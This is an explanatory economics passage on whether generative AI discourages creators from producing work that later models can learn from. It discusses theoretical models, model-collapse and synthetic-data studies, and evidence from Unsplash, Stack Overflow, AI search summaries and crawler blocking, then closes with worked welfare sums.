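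Books also take longer to make than most pictures. Suppose a novel takes $10,000 worth of an author's time, and she is halfway through when the income she can expect from it falls from $12,000 to $7,000. Finishing it takes only another $5,000 worth of her time, so she completes it but doesn't start another. A photographer who uploads every week can respond to falling sales within a month, but this author would look as productive as ever until her next book failed to appear. Established authors probably released some books in 2025 that they had begun when they expected to earn more.

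## Modelling whether creators keep making work that AI can learn from

If that author never starts another book, readers lose a novel and AI companies lose new training data. This loss is part of a feedback loop. A company trains a model on human work, and the model's output competes with that work and lowers creators' income. Some creators then produce less work, some make something different, and some start using the model themselves. The company trains its next model on whatever they made in the meantime.

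The studies of images and books cover the middle of this loop. Economists have relied on mathematical models for the rest, and two of them lead to nearly opposite conclusions.

### Why creators ignore what their work is worth to later models

Suppose the illustrator whose drawing costs $25,000 expects to earn $22,500 from it. The drawing would also improve later image models by an amount worth $5,000 to the people who use them. That makes it worth at least $27,500 altogether, which is more than it costs to make. But she receives none of the $5,000, so she doesn't make it. If T is the value of a work to later models, the work is worth making when

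R + M + T ≥ F,

but its creator still decides by whether R + M ≥ F. Economists call T an externality, meaning an effect on other people that the person deciding has no reason to consider.

An AI company could solve the problem by paying her a little over $2,500. But it has little reason to pay if it expects to train on the published drawing anyway, or if its rivals could train on a drawing it paid for.

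Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, apply the same reasoning to knowledge in general. In their model, someone who studies investing learns what suits her and also adds a little to shared knowledge about investing. If AI can tell her what suits her, she studies less and adds less. When AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, shared knowledge eventually disappears. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that summaries of this result often omit the condition about effort. The collapse doesn't happen if people go on studying almost as much as before.

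### Volunteers who take on harder questions

*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) models a website like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free and AI companies train on the answers. A user posts a question, and a randomly chosen contributor decides whether to answer it. If she doesn't, another contributor gets the chance in the next round.

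An answer is worth V to users. Every contributor gets αV from it, whoever wrote it, because they like having answers available. The person who writes it also gets a personal reward u, such as reputation points, and bears a cost of C + x, where C is the same for everyone and x varies from person to person.

Each contributor would prefer somebody else to do the work, but if nobody does, the answer comes late or never. She answers when her x is below a cut-off, at which answering and waiting are equally good:

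αV + u − (C + x) = αV × δq ÷ (1 − δ(1 − q)).

The left side is what she gets from answering. The right side is what she can expect to get if she leaves the question to others. Here q is the chance that a randomly chosen contributor would answer it. An answer that comes one round later is worth δ times as much, where δ is less than 1.

Now suppose an AI model can answer the easiest questions instantly and for free. Users ask it first and post only the questions it can't answer. A contributor who sees a posted question knows that others are less likely to answer it, so she has more reason to do so herself, and the cut-off rises.

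The table gives an example in which V is 1, α is 0.8, C and u are both 0.2, δ is 0.9, and x ranges evenly from 0 to 1.

| | Highest x at which people answer | Chance that a random contributor answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.248 | 24.8% |
| AI answers everything with x below 0.1 | 0.293 | 19.3% |
| Same AI, and u falls from 0.2 to 0.105 | 0.248 | 14.8% |

With AI, people answer questions with an x between 0.248 and 0.293, which they would previously have left unanswered. Gans concludes that the range of material available for training grows and that AI is unlikely to destroy its own source of data.

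However, the chance that a contributor answers falls by about a fifth, so people write fewer answers overall. This does little harm if the missing answers weren't worth training on, which is plausible because the AI could already supply them. An easy question about a new programming language would still go to people until a model had learned the answer.

The last row of the table shows one way the result could fail. Gans warns that the personal reward might shrink, because fewer users are there to award points or because contributors resent giving free training data to AI companies. In this example, losing a little under half of the reward is enough to cancel the rise in the cut-off. A website funded by advertising might also lose so many visitors that it has to close. The model also uses x for both the difficulty of a question and how hard a particular person finds it, which can be very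 different when the person is an expert.

### Why a single buyer underpays most for original work

*Market Design for AI* models a single AI company that buys work from many creators, who work for money and have strong legal rights over what they make. The company offers each creator a price per unit of effort. The creators decide how much effort to put in, and the company then buys their work and trains on it.

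The paper treats each work as an attempt at the best response to a user's request:

work = best response + the creator's own error + β × shared error.

More effort reduces the creator's own error. The shared error is a trend or prejudice that many creators have in common, and β measures how closely a creator follows it. An original creator has a β near zero, and an imitator has a high one. If h is each creator's effort and v is the variance of the shared error, the precision of the AI model is

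K = Σh − (Σβh)² ÷ (1/v + Σβ²h).

The first term is everyone's total effort. The second subtracts the effort wasted because many works repeat the same error. The company earns more when its model is more precise.

Suppose an original musician will record for one hour if the company pays $25 an hour, for two hours at $50 an hour, and so on. Each hour is worth $100 to the company, because nobody else supplies anything like it.

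| Hours | Pay per hour | Total pay | Value to the company | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $25 | $100 | $75 |
| 2 | $50 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| 3 | $75 | $225 | $300 | $75 |
| 4 | $100 | $400 | $400 | $0 |

Four hours would be best for the musician and the company together, since up to that point an extra hour is worth more than it costs her. But to buy more hours, the company has to pay a higher rate for every hour, including the ones it could have had for less, so it makes the most profit by buying two.

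Now suppose many other musicians play in the same popular style and have the same costs. If each of them records for h hours, the recordings are worth

$100 × h ÷ (1 + h)

per musician. The first hour from each is worth $50 and the second only about $17, because the company already has plenty of similar music. The best amount is one hour each, at $25. The company buys about 0.7 of an hour, at about $17 an hour. If it cut back further, it would lose the most useful part of what these musicians supply.

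The imitators therefore record 30 percent less than would be best, while the original musician records 50 percent less. The paper calls this difference the "originality penalty". The original musician still earns more per hour than the imitators ($50 against $17), but her pay is further below what her work is worth.

The introduction to *Market Design for AI* attributes the penalty to the AI company's preference for representative data. This is a little misleading, because in the paper's equations the company values an hour of original work more than an hour of ordinary work. The company can underpay because it is the only buyer. The January 2026 draft attributed low prices to the similarity of creators' work, but the July version shows that the company's power over prices causes them, and that similarity only determines who loses most. If several AI companies bid for the musician's time,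 her pay would rise towards $100 an hour. The paper proposes an intermediary that bargains for all creators, which might have the same effect.

### How a good AI model could make later ones worse

The second half of the paper follows the market over time. It also introduces the problem that the company can't tell original work from imitation when it buys, so it pays everyone the same price.

Suppose the company already has so much ordinary music that more of it is worth nothing. One seller in ten is original, and an original hour is worth $100. If the company buys an hour from each of ten sellers, it gets $100 worth of useful material, so it will never pay more than $10 an hour. In general,

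highest price = value of original work × share of sellers who are original.

The musician who makes original work will leave if she can earn $40 an hour by teaching. A higher price wouldn't necessarily bring her back, because the paper assumes that it attracts proportionally more imitators than original creators. As the share of original creators among sellers fell, so would the most the company could afford to pay.

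Meanwhile, imitators rely on AI more as it improves, and their work becomes more alike. The paper represents this by letting the variance of the shared error grow with the model's precision:

v = σ² + λK,

where σ² is the variance that would exist without AI and λ measures how much imitators depend on it. If every original creator leaves, even an unlimited supply of imitative work can't raise precision above the K at which

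K × β² × (σ² + λK) = 1.

For example, if β is 1 and σ² is 0.1, the ceiling is 10 when imitators ignore AI (λ = 0), but only 2.7 when λ is 0.1. A model trained earlier on original work could start above its ceiling and decline towards it as that data went out of date. The paper calls this the "curse of precision", because a good model triggers the decline.

The paper shows that original creators could leave, but whether they would depends on what else they could earn. It also assumes that the company considers only immediate profit. According to the paper, original creators would stay if the company could pay them more than imitators. The assumption that old data steadily loses its value makes sense for news, but much less for drawings of hands. On the stock-image site, human artists responded to AI by making pictures that looked less like everyone else's, whereas imitators in the model do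 the opposite.

### Why the two models disagree

Gans's optimism depends on contributors who care whether a question gets an answer. If they don't, α is zero and the equation for the cut-off becomes

x = u − C,

with or without AI. Suppose someone receives 0.5 for each answer and C is 0.2. She answers questions with an x of up to 0.3 before AI arrives, and she does the same afterwards. AI takes the cheapest third of her work and gives her no reason to attempt anything harder. An illustrator who draws for a living is more like this contributor than like Gans's volunteers, since she gains nothing when an image model makes a poster that she could have sold.

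The models also differ on how AI affects the next round of training data. In Gans's model, people concentrate on what AI can't do, so their answers add something new for it to learn. In *Market Design for AI*, imitators use AI in their own work, so patterns from its output re-enter the training data in work credited to people. Both effects could occur on the same website. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers after contributors began using ChatGPT, partly out of concern that people would post them to collect reputation points.

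The two models disagree less when Gans lets an AI company pay for answers. Higher pay makes each contributor more willing to answer, but it also gives her more reason to wait, because she expects that somebody else will answer. The company therefore gets less for its money than it would if contributors ignored one another, and it doesn't pay for some answers that would be worth more than they cost. Both models thus predict that a single AI company would buy too little human work.

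Neither model includes ordinary customers who pay for the work. In *Market Design for AI*, creators make no effort if the company can take their work for free, because they have no other income. A novelist with loyal readers would keep writing. A payment for training would add to R in her entry condition, but the main threat to her is that generated books will take her readers. An analyst studying such a market should first estimate the lost sales, then use *Market Design for AI* to work out how much of the loss AI companies might be willing to replace.

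### How model collapse differs from training feedback

Training feedback works through people's decisions. *Model collapse*, by contrast, is the loss of quality or variety that can occur when developers train models on the output of earlier models. It could happen even if everyone kept making what they make now.

Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a rare breed of goat, and a model generates 1,000 pictures to train its successor. The chance that none of them shows the goat is

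(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000,

or about 37 percent. If the goat is missing, the next model can't learn what it looks like unless somebody supplies a new picture or has kept an old one.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested what happens when models learn from generated text, using simple word-prediction models and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each model learned from text that the previous one had generated, sometimes mixed with fresh passages from the book. After 12 rounds with no fresh text, the training text had kept only 20 percent of its original coverage of rare words. It kept 49 percent when a tenth of each round's text was fresh, and 75 percent when three-tenths was. When Le kept all the earlier text and added each round's text to it, no rare words disappeared.

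However, old text doesn't contain new facts. Le also invented 2,000 people, each living in a city, and trained a small language model on sentences about where they lived. In one test, 40 percent of the people moved between rounds and 30 percent of the text was fresh. When each model built on the one before it, 21 percent of the later models' answers named a city the person had already left. With entirely fresh text, the figure was at most 3 percent.

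Researchers disagree about how dangerous model collapse is, partly because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with an image generator, errors doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the errors had increased, but another team looking at the same graph disagreed because the errors had stopped increasing.

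Many of the alarming early results came from experiments that threw away all the data after each round. AI companies don't do that, and when real and generated data accumulate together, errors generally stop growing. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore think catastrophic failure is unlikely, but they expect models to lose some rare material.

The mathematical results also depend on their assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical conditions, models that learn from accumulated data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also gives artificial examples in which those conditions fail and collapse is extremely fast. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent of generated data can stop a model from improving as it learns from more data. That would be a serious problem for a company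 trying to build a better model, but it is different from the model getting worse.

Generated text already makes up far more than 0.1 percent of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of the web pages that automated programs can collect contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. Some of these pages contain new human knowledge that AI only helped to word, so 24 percent is an upper limit on the share that only repeats a model's output.

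On the sites with the most important links from other sites, the figure was only 11.6 percent. A developer could avoid a lot of generated text by favouring those sites. But the least-linked sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor, which may contain knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

Le also combines model collapse with training feedback. In this model, people can either ask an AI model for a fact or pay to find it out themselves. Let z be the cost of finding out, as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. While the AI is right more often than 1 − z of the time, asking it is the better choice, so more people ask and fewer supply fresh facts. Its accuracy then falls until the two choices are equally good, at

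accuracy = 1 − z.

If finding out costs 0.3, the AI ends up right 70 percent of the time. When a fraction r of all facts changes between one AI release and the next, and models otherwise copy text perfectly, the share of training text that must come from people who found out for themselves is

r(1 − z) ÷ (z(1 − r)).

If r is 5 percent, about 12 percent of people have to keep finding things out. If AI writes half of the training text directly, the share is about 25 percent. The loop therefore stabilizes instead of collapsing, but people end up no better off than without AI. That last result holds only if finding out costs everyone the same, because otherwise the people with the highest costs gain. Le hasn't tested this part of the model on real users.

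### Can AI companies manage without published human work?

Developers also generate training text deliberately. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web pages and *synthetic data*, which is text generated by another model. Some of this text was rephrased web pages, and some was new text in the style of a textbook.

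Mixtures gave the best results. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Models trained only on rephrased text had no such advantage, and those trained only on generated textbooks did noticeably worse.

Rephrasing therefore lets developers get more out of the human writing they have. It doesn't supply new facts or styles, because it only rewords pages that somebody has already written. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training, on models much smaller than the leading ones, so the best proportion of rephrased text could be different for those. They also found that a larger generator didn't necessarily produce better training text.

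Generated data is more useful when something other than the model can check it. A computer can run code to see whether it works, so a developer can generate thousands of programs and train on the ones that pass. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similar system. The system starts with verified examples, such as human-written ones, generates new tasks that target the current model's weaknesses, and has a strong, verified labeler supply the answers. Each new model learns from all the verified data so far. With reliable checks, a company can keep improving its models without waiting for people to publish more solutions.

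Filtering text by how plausible it looks can do more harm than not filtering it. In one experiment, Le repeatedly trained a small language model on the half of its output that it rated most likely. The training text kept only 5 percent of its original coverage of rare words, compared with 57 percent when Le chose the half at random. Models give unusual phrases a low probability, so this kind of filter removes the material that is hardest to replace.

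According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the proposed remedies for model collapse all assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels for it. A developer collecting songs from the web may have none of these. Songs also lack a test of quality as clear as running a program to see whether it works. Listeners' ratings can help, but only for choosing among existing songs.

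AI companies can also commission work that they never publish. *Market Design for AI* notes that they already pay people based on things they can check, such as whether code passes its tests, how well an answer scores against detailed criteria, or whether an expert has the right credentials. Commissioning turns some of T into income for whoever does the work. Because the company deals with its suppliers directly, it may be able to pay more for original work, which would remove original creators' main reason to leave. A single powerful buyer could still underpay them.

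This reduces the need for published work, but people still have to do the work. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly conclude that synthetic data can keep shared knowledge from disappearing completely, but that AI can still discourage people from adding to that knowledge unless the synthetic data is a perfect substitute for human effort.

Commissioning works best when a company knows what its model lacks. For example, it can order 500 worked problems in tax law and ask an accountant to check them. If it wants a musical style that nobody has thought of yet, it can't describe what to make. It could pay musicians to experiment, but like a record label, it would have to pay for many recordings without knowing which would be worth learning from.

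## Checking whether the supply of training material is shrinking

Gans expects people to turn to work that AI can't do, while *Market Design for AI* expects original creators to leave. The total amount of new work could fall in both cases, so counting new works can't show who is right. An analyst also needs to know how many of them would teach a model something new, and whether AI developers may use them:

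usable new material = new works × share that would teach a model something new × share of those that developers may use.

Suppose photographers upload 1,000 photos a month to a website, and 100 of the photos are useful for AI training because they show something no earlier photo does. If uploads fall to 400 but still include 100 useful ones, developers lose no useful material. If uploads stay at 1,000 but half of the useful photos come from people who forbid AI training, developers lose half of the useful material.

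### Photographers whose pictures became training data

About 360,000 photographers have shared some 6 million pictures on Unsplash, nearly all of them free for anyone to use. In August 2020, the site released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos that companies could use to train AI. The photographers weren't paid and could opt out only by deleting their photos. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) uses the release to study how people react when their work becomes training data.

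Unsplash chose the photos by searching its database for pictures that its editors had featured and its software had tagged "nature". The search stopped at 25,000 results without sorting them first, so the choice among eligible photos was largely arbitrary. The researchers compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one photo in the dataset with 3,754 who had eligible photos but none in the dataset.

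By May 2023 about 4.5 percent of the included photographers had left the site, compared with 3.8 percent of the excluded ones. The change in uploads was much larger. Included photographers had been uploading 2.9 photos a month, and the study estimates that the release reduced this by 1.1, or 38 percent. Those who advertised that they were available for hire cut back by about 1.6 photos a month, and the others by 0.7. People with professional equipment also cut back more than people without it. (Professionals may have uploaded more to begin with, so the difference could be smaller in percentage terms.)

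The study isolates photographers' reaction to being used for training from any effect of lost sales, because Unsplash photos were free before and after the release, and the image generators that arrived later competed with included and excluded photographers alike. Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons, as Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* points out, but two results suggest that they knew about the dataset and disliked it. Photographers with several pictures in it reduced their uploads by 45 percent, compared with 22 percent for those with only one. Included photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a later programme that pays contributors and forbids AI training.

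The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Photographers with many eligible photos were more likely to have one chosen, so the excluded photographers were less active, uploading only about one photo a month. If everyone's uploads had fallen by a third for an unrelated reason, the included group would have lost about one photo a month and the excluded group a third of one. A difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly count that gap as an effect of the dataset. Peukert and colleagues got broadly similar results with a method that compares percentages, but those results were sensitive to the most active photographers.

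The researchers also compared the keywords on new photos with those on photos uploaded before mid-2019. After the release, new pictures by the photographers in the study were about 5 percent more similar to the old ones on average, and each had about 28 percent more close matches. Individual photographers hardly changed what they uploaded, but those with more unusual pictures seem to have cut back the most. Newer estimates from Esade put the loss of variety at around 4 percent over three years and the increase in repetition at only 2.5 percent. Keywords are a rough guide, because two photos tagged "forest" and "mist" may look nothing alike.

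The researchers could also see Instagram posts by 1,084 of the photographers, and the number of posts didn't fall. Like the digital artists who withheld work from DeviantArt, the photographers seem to have kept publishing elsewhere. AI developers lost pictures that came with clear permission, but the photographers may have taken as many pictures as before.

### The collapse of Stack Overflow

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs were among the first to measure what happened to Stack Overflow after ChatGPT came out. An early version of their study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), compares it with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was a less practical substitute. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 percent relative to the others. Users' votes on posts stayed about the same, so the missing posts don't seem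 to have been worse than average.

*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the fall had reached 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. According to Liu (2026) in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that activity fell most where ChatGPT could answer questions people used to answer.

These early studies covered only the beginning of the decline. The table uses yearly totals from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

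| Period | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

ChatGPT isn't responsible for all of this decline. It came out at the end of November 2022, and questions had already fallen by 28 percent between 2020 and 2022. Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderators, and that the company objects that the number of questions is a poor measure of the site. The objection is reasonable if the site had already answered the missing questions many times.

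### Whether the missing questions were easy or hard

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT, about 33 percent were basic and 15 percent were advanced. Three years later, 7 percent were basic and 54 percent were advanced. Almost all of the decline in easy questions came from subjects that people had already asked about many times, as Gans's model would predict.

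But the number of advanced questions fell too. If the Python figures apply to the whole site, it fell 89 percent, from about 16,700 a month in 2022 (15 percent of 111,000) to about 1,800 in December 2025, when the site received 3,314 questions altogether.

AI may have caused only part of that fall. Han and colleagues estimate that by late 2025, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80 percent below its earlier trend. For every 100 questions expected from that trend, including 15 advanced ones, the site received 20, including 11 advanced ones. Even on this more cautious estimate, the number of advanced questions was more than a quarter below the trend.

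In Gans's model, people keep posting hard questions and others become more willing to answer them. The data may differ from this because AI models had learned to answer many of the questions that Han and colleagues class as advanced. Those questions would then count as easy in Gans's sense, and losing them would do less harm to later AI models. Or programmers may have stopped posting hard questions because so few people were left to answer them, which would do more harm. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

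The rise in difficulty may also be smaller than it looks. Four people tried to rate 324 questions, and the researchers checked the AI model's ratings against only the 124 that all four rated identically. This left out the questions that were hardest to classify. By another measure, the complexity of the code in people's questions, difficulty rose only 4.9 percent above its trend.

A question can be hard without being about anything new. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) looked for new subjects by finding tags that first appeared after ChatGPT's release. In the following year, 3.3 percent of questions from people who had mostly written answers before ChatGPT carried such a tag, compared with 1.9 percent from people who had mostly asked questions. Questions from people who had mostly answered were more likely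 to raise new subjects, but this doesn't show that these people raised new subjects more often than before, because the tags didn't exist before ChatGPT's release.

The experienced contributors asked about as many questions as before but wrote fewer answers. People who had mostly asked questions wrote more answers, on average, than their earlier trend predicted. Those answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and the people who had asked the questions accepted a smaller share of them. The number of answers could therefore rise while the amount of new human knowledge in them falls.

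Some of the missing material probably still exists in private. A programmer who asks an AI model about a new bug may come back and tell it whether the fix worked. The company that runs the model could learn from that conversation if its terms allow it, but other AI companies and the next programmer with the same bug can't.

### How lost visits can lead to less published work

Many websites pay for new articles with advertising, so they need visitors. Google now answers many searches with an AI Overview, a generated summary that usually appears above the links. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on how these summaries affect visits, conducted with 1,065 American Chrome users in January and February 2026.

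The participants installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, chosen at random, it removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95 percent of the people in this group and in the group with ordinary Google didn't notice a change or weren't sure. (A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, but many of them dropped out or found ways around it.)

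When Google would normally show an overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary links per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. Overviews thus reduced clicks by 38 percent, though a later summary by Agarwal and Sen gives 39.8 percent. Overviews also raised the share of these searches that ended without a click to another website from 54 to 72 percent. When Google wouldn't have shown an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should have if the overviews caused the difference.

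Google produced overviews for about 42 percent of searches. If the other searches led to about 0.65 clicks each, average clicks per search fell from

0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.65 = 0.63

to

0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.65 = 0.54,

or by about 15 percent. People didn't search more often to make up for this, and the links inside the overviews supplied only about 8 percent of clicks.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, also estimate that AI Overviews reduced visits by 15 percent, in their case to 52,262 English Wikipedia articles in 2024. They compared these articles with versions in four other languages whose readers mostly didn't have AI Overviews yet. Their estimate depends on comparing absolute numbers of views. Views of the English articles fell by about 17 percent from one period to the next, and views of the other versions by about 14 percent,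 but the English articles had nearly ten times as many views each, so their absolute fall was much larger. Comparing the percentages instead gives an effect of less than 4 percent, so the experiment is much better evidence.

Fewer visits lead to fewer articles only when an article no longer meets the entry condition, which is that it must earn at least what it costs to write. Suppose a travel website earns 2 cents a visit, and an article that costs $300 to write would get 20,000 visits from Google. The article would bring in $400. If the site loses 15 percent of those visits, the article brings in $340 and is still worth writing. If Google shows an overview on every search for that subject and the site loses 38 percent, the article brings in only $248 and is no longer worth writing. Articles that answer simple factual questions are probably the most at risk, although an AI model would have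 learned very little from many of them.

There is less evidence for this last step. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21 percent of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But Google's AI Overviews reached all American users only in May 2024, so they can't explain the whole fall. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found no fall in newspapers' advertisements for editorial jobs after ChatGPT came out. Publishers added images and interactive features, but the amount of text didn't grow any faster. Most of that study covers the period before AI Overviews, and a newspaper can lay off journalists while advertising some jobs.

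### Websites that block AI crawlers

AI developers collect web pages with programs called crawlers. A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. The file is only a request, but the largest American AI companies have generally respected it. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the share of text in major training collections covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing in April 2023 to more than 5 percent in April 2024. For text from the most actively maintained sites, the share rose to more than a quarter.

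Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that in September 2025 about 11 percent of the million most visited websites blocked the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. Among the top thousand, 25 percent did. Among news outlets, 55 percent of those with a strong record of factual reporting blocked it, compared with 4 percent of those with a poor one.

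A count of web pages wouldn't show this change in quality. In FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training AI, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46 percent in the 2020 release to 0.26 percent in the 2025 release. The share that an AI model rated as educational rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since. But that rating doesn't measure novelty. A clear explanation of photosynthesis would score well even if the collection already had a thousand like it.

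*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which this problem and the loss of visits make each other worse. In the model, AI answers take away the traffic that pays for new content, and the best publishers are the first to block crawlers because they have other income. The open web then both shrinks and gets worse. The blocking by reliable news outlets fits the model, but it doesn't show that those outlets are publishing less.

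Some publishers use blocking to bargain. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and shut out others, so their new articles remain available to a developer that pays. Blocking also seems to reduce traffic. Zhao and Berman estimate that large news publishers lost about 7 percent of their visits in the six weeks after they blocked AI crawlers. Some later removed the blocks.

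When a site blocks developers, they can keep the pages they have already collected. They mainly lose access to the site's new work, and this loss matters most for news.

### What would count as a decline in training-worthy work

To show a decline, researchers would need evidence that people are making less of this work than they would have made without AI. They would have to check everywhere those people publish, because work that disappears from one website may turn up on another. They would also need to separate work that was never made from work that exists but that developers can't use, since a licence can give developers access only to the second kind.

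An AI company could measure novelty more directly than by counting tags. It could train two copies of a model, one with the public work of 2026 and one without, then test both on software, events and artistic styles that were new that year. Repeating this with the work of 2022 would show whether a year of public work now improves a model less than it used to. None of these studies includes such a test.

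Stack Overflow comes closest to meeting the standard. It received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022 and 1,800 a month in the first seven months of 2026. More than 2 percent of the 2022 questions were almost certainly worth training on, so the site now supplies less useful training material even if every new question is worth training on. It is still unclear how much of the decline is due to AI and how much of the knowledge has moved to private conversations or other sites.

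After the Unsplash release, uploads to one site became fewer and more repetitive, but uploads to Instagram didn't visibly fall, so we can't conclude that photographers produced less work. The AI Overviews experiment shows a threat to publishers' income but doesn't measure what they publish. The evidence on crawlers does show that developers have lost access to material. A developer that respects the blocks and buys no licences can collect new articles from fewer of the most reliable news outlets than it could in early 2023, even if journalists are writing as much as ever.

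## Adding up who gains and who loses

An analyst can estimate what each outcome would be worth to the people involved without yet knowing how much new work AI has prevented. The usual method is to add consumer surplus to the seller's profit. In the running example, buyers gain a lot from being able to generate their own illustrations, but the seller loses even more.

### The sums for the illustration

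Before anyone can generate an illustration, 1,000 buyers each pay $100 for something worth exactly $100 to them, so they gain nothing. The seller takes in $100,000, spends $25,000 creating the illustration and keeps $75,000.

Now suppose buyers can generate the $80 version at full costs from $0 to $80, and the seller cuts her price to $50. The 625 people who still buy gain $50 each, or $31,250 altogether. The 375 who generate have full costs between $0 and $30, averaging $15, so they gain an average of $65 each, or $24,375. Buyers gain $55,625 in total, and more than half of that goes to people who never use an image model but pay less.

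| Full cost of generating | Buyers' gain | Seller's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can generate | $0 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| $0 to $80 | $55,625 | $6,250 | $61,875 |
| $0 to $40, if she makes the illustration | $71,250 | −$2,500 | $68,750 |
| $0 to $40, if she doesn't | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| $0, and she doesn't make it | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

In the second row, the total is $13,125 lower than before. The price cut isn't the reason, because every dollar the seller loses on her remaining customers is a dollar they keep. The loss comes from the 375 people who generate. Each of them gives up an illustration worth $100, which would have cost nothing to supply, for one worth $80 that takes an average of $15 worth of effort to make:

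375 × ($20 + $15) = $13,125.

When full costs range from $0 to $40 and the seller doesn't make the illustration, all 1,000 buyers generate their own and gain an average of $60, or $60,000 in total. If she had made it anyway and sold it at $30, the total gain would have been $68,750. The illustration would add $8,750 more than it costs, but making it isn't profitable for her. If it would also have been worth $5,000 to users of later image models, the loss from not making it is $13,750.

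An improvement in AI can therefore leave buyers worse off. The illustration stops being profitable when the highest full cost falls to about $52. At that point, buyers' gains drop from about $66,300 to about $53,800, because they can no longer buy the better version. Their gains then grow again as generating gets easier, and reach $80,000 when it takes no effort, which is more than the total before AI. By then the illustration would add less value than it costs to make.

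### When self-production raises the total

If c is the cost of supplying one more copy, a buyer who generates instead of buying raises the total only when

S − k > B − c.

But she chooses by comparing S − k with B − P. The price matters to her, but it is only a transfer to the seller. If the price is well above c, some people will generate the product themselves even though doing so lowers the total. In the running example, c is zero and S is always less than B, so everyone who switches to generating lowers the total. Other assumptions give different results.

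The example assumes that everybody could afford the illustration before AI. Suppose it is worth only $40 to another 600 people. The seller earns more by charging $100 and ignoring them, so they go without. If each can now generate a version worth $35 at a full cost of $10, they gain $25 each, or $15,000 altogether. That exceeds the $13,125 loss and raises the total to $76,875. The beginner who could never have licensed a good song is in the same position as these 600 people.

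Tailoring can have the same effect. If a café owner can generate music that suits her café better than anything on sale, S may be greater than B. A generated track worth $120 to her, with a full cost of $15, adds $5 to the total even if it replaces a recording worth $100 that would have cost nothing to supply.

For commissioned work, c includes the seller's time. Suppose a client values a designer's logo at $700 and pays $500 for it. She could generate a logo worth $600 to her at a full cost of $150, for a gain of $450. If the designer can earn $400 from other work in the same hours, the commission adds only $300 to the total, so generating the logo is better by $150. If the designer can't find other work, the commission adds $700, and generating is worse by $250. The two are equal when the designer's time is worth $250 elsewhere. Some freelancers replaced their lost income by moving into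 programming and others didn't, so the answer probably varies by designer.

The sums also treat all of the full cost as used up. Any part of a subscription fee above the AI company's cost of providing the service is profit, which an analyst should add back to the total. If $5 of the average $15 were profit, the loss of $13,125 would shrink by $1,875.

### Why GDP is a poor guide to these gains

Gross domestic product (GDP) values most of what a country produces at the prices people pay. If the 1,000 buyers are households, their spending on the illustration falls from $100,000 to $31,250 once they can generate their own. That drop is more than five times as large as the fall in the total gain. When generating takes no effort, they spend nothing on illustrations, and the total gain is at its highest. Overall GDP may not fall, because people can spend the money they save on something else, but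 GDP leaves out most of what they make for themselves.

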